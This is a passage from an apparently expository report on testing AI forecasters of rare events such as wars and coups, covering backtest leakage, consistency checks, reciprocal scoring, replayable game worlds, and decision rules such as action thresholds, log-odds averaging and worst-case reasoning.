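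These disputes explain much of the disagreement about 2025–2026, for which the correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30. For 2027–2028, which had not yet begun, it was 0.88. But much of that agreement came from events that had already happened in 2025–2026, such as mass pardons of the president's allies, which everyone thought likely to happen again. As with civil wars, a first occurrence is harder to forecast than a repeat, and the correlation for events that had not happened was 0.65.

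The AI forecasters' explanations also show how hard it is to choose a base rate after a possible break. Some used the rate at which governments had investigated opponents since Watergate, which makes sense if recent years are an exception. Others used the rate in 2025 and 2026, which makes sense if those years are the new normal. FutureSearch gave the events of 2027–2028 an average probability of 42%, compared with 34% for Mantic and 31% for Preseen. Those forecasts can't be fully scored until the end of 2028.

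## Testing forecasts that events will not grade

Forecasts of American politics in 2028 can be checked once the period ends. The outcome is a much weaker check on a 1% forecast of war between two nuclear states in the coming year, which will almost certainly resolve no and would very likely do so even if the true chance were 5%. Researchers have therefore tested forecasters in other ways, using past events, logical rules, other forecasters' judgments, and replayable games, but a forecaster can pass any of these tests and still be badly wrong about a war.

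### Why feedback is missing

Most forecasts of disaster cover years in which no disaster happens. If one does happen, it may happen only once, and whoever gave that single event the highest probability will score best, whether the number came from good evidence or a habit of predicting disaster.

A warning can also prompt action that prevents the event, so the outcome no longer tests the original forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of attack in each of 50 crises, which would be correct if nobody responded. Governments reinforce the borders in all 50, which lowers the chance to 5%, so two or three attacks happen instead of ten. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.070. A rival who said 5% every time would get a better score, 0.048, even though those forecasts would have prompted no one to act. A developer who recalibrated the system on this record would lower its next warnings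 to 5%. If governments then stopped reinforcing borders, the risk would return to 20%.

If governments act on every forecast above 10%, no single forecast can be right in this example. A forecast of 20% leads them to reinforce the border, which lowers the risk to 5%, while a forecast of 5% leaves the risk at 20%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they reinforce the border, but each crisis tests only one of them.

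### Backtests and leakage

A backtest on past events can supply hundreds of outcomes in an afternoon, and developers can repeat it. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* points out that they can't repeat a live forecast, because the world has changed by the time they try again. But information about the outcomes can leak into a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens through search results, training data and the choice of questions.

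The choice of questions can reveal the answer even if the forecaster sees no later news. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question has already resolved can rule out yes. Halawi and colleagues' data for their 2024 system included the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved by early 2024 only if a war had begun. At least 3.8% of their questions had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another set. Questions about wars and coups are especially prone to this flaw because those with distant deadlines can resolve early only as yes.

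Writing questions from old news introduces a similar bias, because reporters write about what happened. One set written this way included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers exploited such patterns to answer over 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

Search results leak later information in less obvious ways. Sites update pages without changing the date, as probably happened in the Iran war test described earlier. Search engines also rank old pages by what interests people now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began.

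Training data are the hardest source to check. Developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff as guidance for users, but the training data can include some later information. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it didn't know when the US and Chinese presidents had met that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in October. A model's training data can't include events after its release, but testers who use only those events have to wait for them to happen.

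Murphy used four defences against leakage when testing the BLF system. The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast, a language model discarded results whose text contained later information, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the program blocked web pages that might show the answer. A second language model then audited 2,272 search results. The defences had removed 320 of the 341 results that this model considered leaks, along with 577 harmless ones, so the forecaster lost some legitimate evidence. According to the audit, about 1.5% of the results that got through contained later information. Because each question involves many results, 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18%) had at least one flagged result. Murphy doesn't claim to have ruled out leakage, and no person checked the second model's verdicts.

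Even a few leaks could make a forecaster look good at predicting coups. Suppose a backtest includes ten coups, and a forecaster without leaked information would have given each a 2% chance. If leaked articles reveal two of them and the forecaster gives those 95%, the average forecast for the ten coups rises to about 21%. Forecasts for cases without a coup stay near 2%, because few articles report that a coup didn't happen, so the forecaster appears to have warned of coups. This example is close to a worst case for an 18% exposure rate, since a flagged article may contain later information without revealing whether a coup happened.

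Even a clean backtest can reward a system for gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about 2025 before the 2024 US election. Because so many answers depend on the election, a system that assumes one candidate will win has about an even chance of doing extremely well. The researchers recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that the same event doesn't decide every result.

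### Consistency checks

Testers can check some forecasts without waiting for any outcome, because probabilities must be logically consistent. For example, a war within a month is also a war within a year, so the probability of war within a month can't be higher than the probability of war within a year. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents automatic tests based on ten such rules. A program writes logically related questions, asks the forecaster each one separately and measures how far the answers depart from the rule.

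The table gives hypothetical violations of five rules. The last two columns show how strongly violations correlated with worse Brier scores across the forecasters tested, first on questions from forecasting platforms and then on questions written from news articles.

| Rule | Forecasts that break it | Platforms | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | War 2%, no war 95% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
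| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 2% in one wording, 5% in another | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event can't be likelier than something it implies | War within a month 3%, within a year 2% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Mobilization 10%, war if mobilization 30%, both 1% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The overall chance is an average of the conditional ones | War 2%, but 4% if talks succeed and 5% if they fail | 0.20 | −0.11 |

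Their main measure of a violation is the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. The researchers treat the forecasts as prices in a market where a trader who moves a price earns the logarithm of the new probability of what happens, minus the logarithm of the old one. The forecaster in the first row gives war 2% but gives no war 95%, which implies a 5% chance of war. The trader moves war to 3.17% and no war to 96.83%. If war occurs, the trader gains ln(3.17/2), or 0.462, on the first price and loses ln(5/3.17), or 0.455, on the second. If it doesn't, the trader loses 0.012 on the first and gains 0.019 on the second, so the profit is 0.007 either way.

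Paleka and colleagues count a violation only when the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from giving two opposite outcomes 50% and 60%. The forecaster above therefore passes, although one answer puts the risk of war at two and a half times the other. The measure is stricter near zero than near 50%, where the same three-point gap (50% and 53%) yields only about an eighth of the profit. Even so, tests of rare-event forecasts should use a lower threshold.

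The second measure allows for noise differently. It compares a real forecaster with a hypothetical one that runs a consistent model of the world many times and reports how often each event happens. Chance would make even the hypothetical forecaster's answers slightly inconsistent, and the measure expresses the real forecaster's violations as a multiple of this variation.

Consistency tracks accuracy to some extent. With all ten rules combined, the profit measure had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions, compared with 0.55 and 0.38 for a test of general knowledge. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that consistency itself improves forecasts. The single rule that best tracked accuracy was the one for conditional probabilities. All the models date from 2024, and even o1-mini,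 one of the better reasoning models at the time, broke the rule about opposites on more than half the questions.

The researchers also tried to improve a forecaster by correcting its inconsistencies. For each question, the program asked related questions and moved the answer to the value a trader would choose. This made the forecasts more consistent under the rules it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency under other rules. A model trained to pass such checks may therefore pass them without forecasting any better.

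Forecasts can easily be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose the true chance of war between two countries is 1% a month, or 11% a year. A forecaster who says 0.1% a month and 1.2% a year is consistent but understates the risk about tenfold. Consistency checks also allow some odd answers, such as a 3% chance of war within a month and 3% within a year, which implies that the risk vanishes after the first month. Passing a check therefore rules out only one kind of error, although failing one proves that at least one answer is wrong.

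### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts can also be scored against those of other good forecasters instead of the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organizers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If the other group is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict its median is to forecast the event as accurately as possible.

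In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or no reward for accuracy. The reciprocal group was as accurate as the group scored against outcomes, and both were more accurate than the third. In a second study, two groups of highly accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The groups converged on a ranking of the policies that the researchers consider sound in hindsight. No outcome could have settled those estimates, because no one could observe the same pandemic both with and without each policy.

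Forecasters can also agree without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. None of them gains by changing their answer alone, so any of these answers can persist. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too. The method therefore depends on recruiting people who care about being right.

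Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the other group probably lacks. The researchers address this by using large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This works less well for secret decisions. If each person has a 0.1% chance of hearing about a planned attack, the chance that the whole group misses it is 95%, and someone who does hear of it earns more by leaving it out of their forecast.

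Shared error is the most serious weakness of reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters assigned probabilities of only 9%, 7% and 20% to the results AI later achieved. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a superforecaster well for answers close to these. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for catastrophes because accuracy feedback is so slow, but slow feedback also lets a shared error go unnoticed for a long time. Panels of AI forecasters would make this worse, because two groups of copies of one model would predict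 each other almost perfectly, and models from different companies also share many errors.

### Early signs and conditional trees

Some distant events have warning signs that can be checked sooner. A forecaster might give a 2% chance of nuclear war between two countries by 2050, and a 10% chance that their armies will clash within five years. If the forecaster would raise the 2% to 8% after a clash, consistency requires lowering it to about 1.3% if there is none. The average size of the change is 10% × 6 points plus 90% × 0.67 points, or 1.2 points.

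A more alarming sign may be much less useful. Suppose an accidental missile launch has a 0.1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 50%. The expected change in the forecast is about 0.1 percentage points, because the launch will almost certainly not happen and its absence would barely change the forecast. Researchers call the expected benefit of learning the answer to a question the question's value of information.

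In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find better questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They built trees of conditional questions by asking 21 experts and three skilled generalists in interviews which events would change their minds, and then which further events would matter if those happened. They wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how it would change their view of the risk.

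The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten from the platforms. The best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, reached 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Even the best early sign would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

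These figures measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, not whether the events are good signs of extinction. The study's other limits include hurried forecasts and very small probabilities. The researchers suggest checking after 2030 whether forecasters changed their minds as they predicted.

When the early signs resolve, an evaluator can score that part of the chain. In the example above, many such cases could show that the forecaster predicts border clashes well, but not whether the chance of nuclear war after a clash is 8% or 0.8%. The tree makes that second estimate explicit, so people can argue about it, but the early outcomes do not test it.

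Near-term accuracy may do little to show whose long-term forecasts are more reliable. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups disagreed widely about the chance of catastrophe by 2100, and their similar short-term records give no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

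### Pooling unlike questions

A tester who cannot find 300 similar crises might find 300 questions on different subjects, such as coups, court rulings, bankruptcies and hurricanes, each with a forecast between 1% and 5%. If the forecasts average 2%, about six events should happen.

Language models can now write the questions with little human effort. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company reports as starting points. The agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents rejected any that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle. That left 1,499, including 168 on international security and diplomacy, 121 on diplomacy over Gaza and 61 on Iran's nuclear programme. A person checked a sample of 100, from which the researchers estimate that about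 96% of the questions were sound, compared with roughly 92% on Metaculus, and that the system settled about 95% correctly.

The researchers had planned to discard as trivial any of these questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but there were so few that they left them in. A question pool for testing forecasts of rare events would need to keep unlikely events and reject only absurd ones.

It would also need more accurate answers. Of the 100 questions in the sample, the system wrongly settled one as yes and one as no, and failed to cancel two that it should have. Errors this rare hardly matter when 29% of the answers are yes. But suppose 500 questions each have a 2% chance, and ten of the events happen. If the system also wrongly settles 1% of the other questions as yes, it reports about 15 events, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to understate every risk by a third. A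 person can fix most of this by rechecking only the yes answers, which would take a little over three hours at the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured.

On such a pool, the less useful forecaster can even be the better calibrated one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of 100 questions on which cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second set of forecasts is much more useful, but it looks badly calibrated because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. It has the better average log score, at −0.032 against −0.056, so testers should report a proper score alongside calibration.

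The method also assumes that skill transfers from one kind of unlikely event to another. Suppose a system gives 2% to 400 questions. Of these, 360 are about business, weather and courts, where the events happen 1.5% of the time, and 40 are about surprise attacks, which happen 6.5% of the time. On average, eight of the 400 events happen, so the 2% forecasts look accurate overall even though the system understates the risk of attack more than threefold. Checking the 40 attack questions separately brings back the small sample that pooling was supposed to avoid.

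Testing a system on cabinet dismissals, company takeovers and snap elections might help. Like attacks, these are decisions that a few people make in private, but they happen often enough to test. A system that misses the signs of a coming dismissal may well miss those of an attack. But generals planning an attack usually try harder to hide it, so success on dismissals would be weaker evidence that a system can forecast attacks than failure would be that it can't.

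### Conditional questions

Conditional forecasts are one suggested way around missing feedback, but making them takes a skill of its own. Alexander reported in November 2026 that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the concept. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The institute was working on a new test, with results due within a few months. Companies including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts.

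Even a correct conditional forecast may not show a government how its action would change the risk of war. Suppose that 20 of 100 crises are severe, with a 20% chance of war, and 80 are mild, with a 1% chance. Sending warships halves the risk in either kind. The government sends them to 16 severe crises and 8 mild ones. War then follows in 6.8% of the crises with warships and 2.0% of those without. Both figures are correct conditional forecasts, but comparing them suggests that warships more than triple the risk, because the government sends them mostly to crises where war is already more likely.

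Karger and colleagues raise the same problem with mask mandates, which governments may impose because deaths are rising. They suggest asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else the same. Alexander describes another remedy, adding more conditions. In the example, a forecaster who also conditions on severity gets 10% with ships and 20% without for severe crises, and 0.5% with ships and 1% without for mild ones. Ten such conditions, each true or false, make 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but not for an AI. Nobody has published a test of how well this works on real events, where only one branch happens.

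### Worlds that researchers can replay

Researchers can save a computer game and play on from the same point with and without a change, so they can observe both outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. It gave language models a report on 11 games at turn 60 and asked 4,655 yes-or-no questions about turns 90 to 270. The models made almost no mistakes about the situation at turn 60, so their errors came from forecasting and not from misreading the report.

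A tester can also estimate an event's probability by running the same saved game many times with different random numbers, which is impossible with a real crisis. The tester can then compare the forecast with how often the event happens. Lee and colleagues propose this as a future extension. If a city has a 1% chance of being captured, 100 replays would produce about one capture, which isn't enough to judge a forecast of 0.2%. With 10,000 replays, there would be about 100 captures, compared with the 20 implied by the forecast.

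The games have already revealed errors that ordinary scoring misses. Lee and colleagues report that models forecasting civilizations' treasuries gave a range of values and a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below it. For forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the outcomes fell below the range.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made better forecasts of such quantities 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead (a correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy across 28 models). The more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds. They detected rapid growth and extrapolated it further, so their forecasts of quantities were further off when war or collapse ended the growth. The same pattern appeared in simulated epidemics, but not in series with steady growth and a similar crash.

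It also appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. Telling the models what the numbers represented helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. The study didn't include deaths in war, which can also rise fast and then stop at a ceasefire, but its results are a good reason to ask AI forecasters for a full range of outcomes, not only the chance of passing one threshold.

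Forecasts of what a single change would do are harder to test. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 475 worlds in the strategy game Freeciv to test eleven models on changes such as adding money to a treasury or altering one civilization's attitude to another. Each saved game was run with the change, without it, and with a placebo, a change that should make almost no difference. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than a forecast of no effect would have. For example, if a change adds 100 gold and a model predicts 250, the model is wrong by 150, while a forecast of no effect is wrong by 100. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. A minister who asked such a model how much a troop deployment would lower the risk of war might get the right direction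 but a greatly exaggerated estimate of the size.

Models' skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to how well they inferred hidden traits and the direction of effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities, but it did worse than chance at inferring civilizations' hidden traits, such as aggressiveness, and was below average at predicting the direction of effects. This is some evidence that a model with a high tournament rank may not be good at answering conditional questions or judging a leader's intentions.

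A replayable world can also solve the problem of warnings that prevent what they predict. In one of Li, Yu and colleagues' Freeciv games, Claude Opus 5 advised an AI player to spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In a real war, observers would know only that the cities didn't fall, but a tester can replay the same Freeciv turns without the advice and count how often the cities fall.

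It is uncertain how far these results apply to real governments. Overall scores on *CivWorldBench* correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with scores on real forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison covered only four to six models. In Lee and colleagues' test, which compared 30 models, scores correlated at 0.43 with those on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Both comparisons used ordinary questions, not questions about wars or coups. The civilizations in these games also follow fixed programs, whereas a real leader who learns that others expect an attack can postpone it, disguise it or strike sooner.

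## Deciding on an action when the probability may be wrong

These tests can't show whether a 2% forecast of war should have been 0.5% or 5%, but a leader who receives the forecast still has to decide whether to act. Often the leader doesn't need to know which figure is right, because the best choice is the same for every plausible figure.

### The action threshold

Suppose a government can take a precaution that costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a war that would cost 200 units. If the chance of war is p, the precaution saves 100p units on average. It is worth taking when 100p is more than 1, so the action threshold is a 1% chance of war.

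*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives the simplest version of this rule for someone organizing an outdoor event. Cancelling costs C whatever the weather, and going ahead costs pL on average, where p is the probability of bad weather and L is the loss it would cause. The organizer should therefore cancel if p is above C/L. If a precaution removes only a share e of the risk, the threshold is C/(eL), which here is 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1%. A leader may be as unsure of e and L as of p. If the precaution cuts the risk by only a tenth, the threshold rises to 5%. If it still halves the risk but the war would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

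Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and saves 100 if war breaks out. If advisers disagree about whether the chance of war is 3% or 10%, they don't need to settle the question, because the precaution saves an average of 3 units at the low end and 10 at the high end. If the range is 0.5% to 4%, the disagreement matters, because the precaution loses an average of half a unit at the low end and gains 3 at the high end, after subtracting its cost. If both ends are equally likely to be right, taking the precaution gains 1.25 units on average. A leader who could first find out which end was right would take it only at 4% and gain 1.5 units on average, so finding out is worth up to 0.25 units. With a range of 3% to 10%, finding out is worth nothing because it wouldn't change the decision.

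Doctors face the same choice when they can order a test before treating a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, between which the doctor should test first. Suppose an intelligence check costs 0.1 units and raises an alarm in 70% of cases where war is coming and 20% of cases where it isn't. With these numbers, the leader should do nothing if the probability of war is below about 0.4%, take the precaution at once if it is above about 2.3%, and order the check in between.

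The forecaster's design can also affect the decision. Murphy's system has a 2% floor on its probabilities, so without a later correction, a leader with a threshold of 1% would take the precaution whatever the evidence.

Some systems give alarms instead of probabilities. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) calculates how good such a system must be for following it to be better than never acting. In the running example, if war has a 0.2% chance each month, the share of wars the system catches must be at least five times the share of quiet months in which it raises an alarm. The news-based model for countries long at peace catches about 31% of outbreaks and raises false alarms in 5% of quiet months, so it just meets this requirement. If the monthly chance is 0.02%, the share of wars caught must be about 50 times the share of quiet months with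 an alarm.

False alarms can also make later alarms less effective. Roulston and Smith (2004) show that when people ignore warnings after too many false ones, the best threshold for issuing a warning can be higher than C/L. If border units became careless and the precaution removed only a quarter of the risk at the same cost, the threshold would double to 2%.

### Precautions that can raise the risk

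A visible mobilization may deter a neighbour or frighten it into attacking first, so the leader needs two probabilities of war, one if the government mobilizes and one if it doesn't. If mobilizing causes a loss of 1 unit, it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of war by more than half a percentage point.

Suppose the chance of war is 2% without mobilization, and that mobilizing has an 80% chance of lowering it to 1% and a 20% chance of raising it to 6%. The average with mobilization is also 2%, so the government would spend a unit without reducing the average risk of war. A higher forecast of war isn't necessarily a reason to mobilize, because the tension that makes war likely may also make the neighbour easier to alarm.

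A single forecast can also mislead because it may already account for a possible government response. Suppose the chance of war is 4% without mobilization and 1% with it, and the forecaster thinks mobilization is twice as likely as not. The forecast is then 2%. A leader who reads this as the risk of doing nothing, and expects mobilizing to halve it, would expect to reduce the expected loss by 2 units, when mobilizing would actually reduce it by 6. Asking for separate forecasts with and without mobilization avoids this mistake, although AI forecasters have been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

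### Weighting an AI forecast against a base rate

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 20% chance of war, but only 1% of similar crises have led to war. One way to combine the two is to average their log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log odds are −1.39 and −4.60, and their average, −2.99, converts back to a probability of 4.8%. The leader can also give the two numbers unequal weights. The table compares the results with a plain weighted average of the probabilities.

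| Weight on the AI's 20% | Averaging log odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| 75% | 10.1% | 15.3% |

The method of combining forecasts matters most for small probabilities and may not change the decision for larger ones. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a governor of Florida who has three forecasts of a hurricane, of 10%, 25% and 70%. Averaging the probabilities gives 35% and averaging the log odds gives 31%, so the governor would probably make the same decision either way.

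If the AI forecaster also started from the 1% base rate, it must have judged its evidence strong enough to multiply the odds of war by about 25 to reach 20%. Giving its forecast a weight of one half in a log-odds average reduces that factor to its square root, about 5. The leader is in effect deciding that the AI overrated its evidence. If the AI judged the evidence correctly, 20% is the right answer, and averaging it with the base rate counts the base rate twice. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns of the same double counting when forecasters share a starting point and someone adds up their log odds.

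Averaging forecasts can also leave the probability too close to the base rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that any method for combining forecasts should take the base rate into account. If an AI forecaster and a human analyst both start from 1%, and each finds separate evidence that multiplies the odds by five, their average is 4.8%, but the combined evidence justifies about 20%.

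The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the best case against averaging log odds. If one of two sources is right and nobody knows which, the correct probability is the plain average. Suppose the AI's 20% assumes that a leaked order is genuine, but the order has an even chance of being a forgery, and the risk of war is 1% if it is forged. The chance of war is then 10.5%, whereas averaging the log odds would give 4.8%. The essay also points out that expected losses are proportional to probabilities, not to log odds, and that one careless estimate near zero can lower an average of log odds without limit.

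A commenter replies with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in 10. The plain average is about one in 100, which would make the tickets look like a bargain. Another commenter notes that on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, averaging log odds has consistently scored better than averaging probabilities. But those were mostly ordinary questions, and a good average score is weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts near 1%.

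The better method depends on what the leader doubts. If the AI tends to overreact to news, averaging log odds is a reasonable correction. If its forecast depends on one fact that may be false, the leader should average the probability if the fact is true and the probability if it is false.

### What could justify a weight

When there is no record of similar events, the leader can first check whether the decision depends on the weight given to the AI's forecast. If the base rate and the threshold for taking the precaution are both 1%, giving any weight to the AI's 20% favours the precaution. If the base rate is 0.2% and the threshold is still 1%, the AI's forecast needs a weight of at least 34% if the leader averages log odds, but only 4% if the leader averages probabilities. Choosing between the two methods is then more important than refining the weight.

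The weight given to the AI's forecast could depend on how closely its separate runs agree. Murphy describes a formula that pulls the average of K runs towards the base rate, in log odds. The weight on the runs is Kτ²/(Kτ² + σ²), where σ is the spread between runs and τ is how far the right answer typically lies from the base rate. With five runs and τ equal to 1, the runs get a weight of 83% if σ is 1 and 36% if σ is 3. When Murphy tuned a simpler version of this rule on ForecastBench, the best setting was no pull, whether or not the model had seen a market price or a base rate. The formula also gives almost full weight to runs that agree only because they all relied on the same false report.

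Past false alarms are better evidence. Suppose the AI would have given about a 20% chance of war in each of ten earlier crises, none of which led to war. If 20% had been right each time, the chance of ten crises without war would be 11%. If 4.8% had been right, it would be 61%. The record therefore supports the lower figure by almost six to one, even though it includes no wars. It takes far fewer crises without war to show that high forecasts are too high than to show that 1% is too high.

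Staff can also check the reasons for the forecast. A forecast based on troop movements that satellite images confirm deserves more weight than one based on five articles repeating the same rumour. Testing the AI on more common secret decisions, such as cabinet dismissals, could provide some further evidence. These checks don't produce a precise weight, so the leader should see how the decision changes across a range of weights.

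### Using one best estimate

The standard rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, calculated from a single best estimate of the probability. If 0.5% and 4% are equally likely to be right, the best estimate is their average, 2.25%, so the government takes the precaution. If the estimates are sound, no other rule does better on average over many decisions.

The main objection is that the best estimate may be arbitrary. If the range is 0.2% to 2%, its midpoint is 1.1%, which favours acting, but averaging the log odds of the two ends gives 0.6%, which doesn't. Even if the leader follows the rule exactly, the decision then depends on which average an analyst chose.

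A leader may also care more about avoiding a very bad outcome than about the average outcome. In Stephenson's example, a hazard occurs on one day in 30 and a precaution costs a tenth of the loss. Accepting false alarms on 8% of safe days minimizes the average loss, while accepting them on 23% minimizes losses in the worst months. An expected-value calculation can include this preference by counting large losses as more than proportionally bad, but someone still has to decide how much more.

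### The worst-case rule

Another approach keeps the whole range of probabilities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People offered $100 for guessing the colour of a drawn ball tend to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because red and black in the second urn would each have to be less likely than 50%, yet their probabilities must add up to 100%.

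Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by proposing that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the one that is worst for it. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour is worth $30 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if following this rule. One condition is that the person never dislikes hedging, meaning that they find a mixture of two equally attractive bets at least as good as either one.

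With a range of 0.5% to 4%, the worst-case expected loss is 8 units without the precaution and 1 + 4, or 5, with it, so the government acts. The rule can also favour inaction. If mobilizing could leave the chance of war between 0.25% and 6%, its worst case is 1 + 12, or 13 units, compared with 8 for not mobilizing, so the government does not mobilize.

The rule's weakness is that only the worst probability counts. A range of 0.001% to 4% leads to the same decision as a range of 3.9% to 4%, and adding one very pessimistic adviser can reverse a decision that fifty others support. A leader can leave out probabilities that have little evidence behind them, but then has to decide how much evidence is enough. The theorem doesn't provide a threshold, because it derives the set of probabilities from a person's choices, not from evidence.

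### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Robust decision making starts with the plans instead of the probabilities. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts calculate how each plan would perform in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for changes that would make it fail less badly.

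Suppose the government can also prepare quietly. This costs half a unit, cuts the risk of war by a quarter, and can't provoke anyone. The table shows the expected loss from each plan in three futures.

| Future | Do nothing | Mobilize visibly | Prepare quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is 0.5%, mobilizing halves it | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Risk is 4%, mobilizing halves it | 8.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Risk is 4%, mobilizing raises it to 6% | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.5 |

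A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it loses than the best plan for that future. Across the three futures, the largest regret is 3 units for doing nothing, 6.5 for mobilizing and 1.5 for preparing quietly. Quiet preparation therefore has the smallest maximum regret, even though it is the best plan in only one of the three futures.

The result depends on which futures the analysts include. Without the third one, mobilizing has the smallest maximum regret. Treating all the futures alike also relies on an unstated judgment about probability. Analysts can reduce this problem by working out what the leader would have to believe to prefer each plan. If the risk is 4%, mobilizing beats quiet preparation unless the chance of provoking the neighbour is above about 19%. Advisers may be able to agree on whether the chance is above 19% even if they can't agree on a number.

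*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared three ways of choosing a robust plan, using a simulated lake that pollution could irreversibly damage at an unknown level. The first gave up some expected performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, the second sought acceptable results across a wide range of futures, and the third kept options open. All three led to similar plans. The paper concluded that robust plans may be better than the plan with the best expected result when uncertainty is deep and there are many options. A leader who can only mobilize or do nothing faces deep uncertainty but does not have many options.

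### Waiting for a better forecast

Keeping options open is worthwhile only if the leader expects to learn something in time to act on it. Jewson and colleagues analyse the decision of an organizer facing possible bad weather, who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel then. The choice depends on how likely Friday's forecast is to justify cancelling, and on how likely bad weather is if it doesn't.

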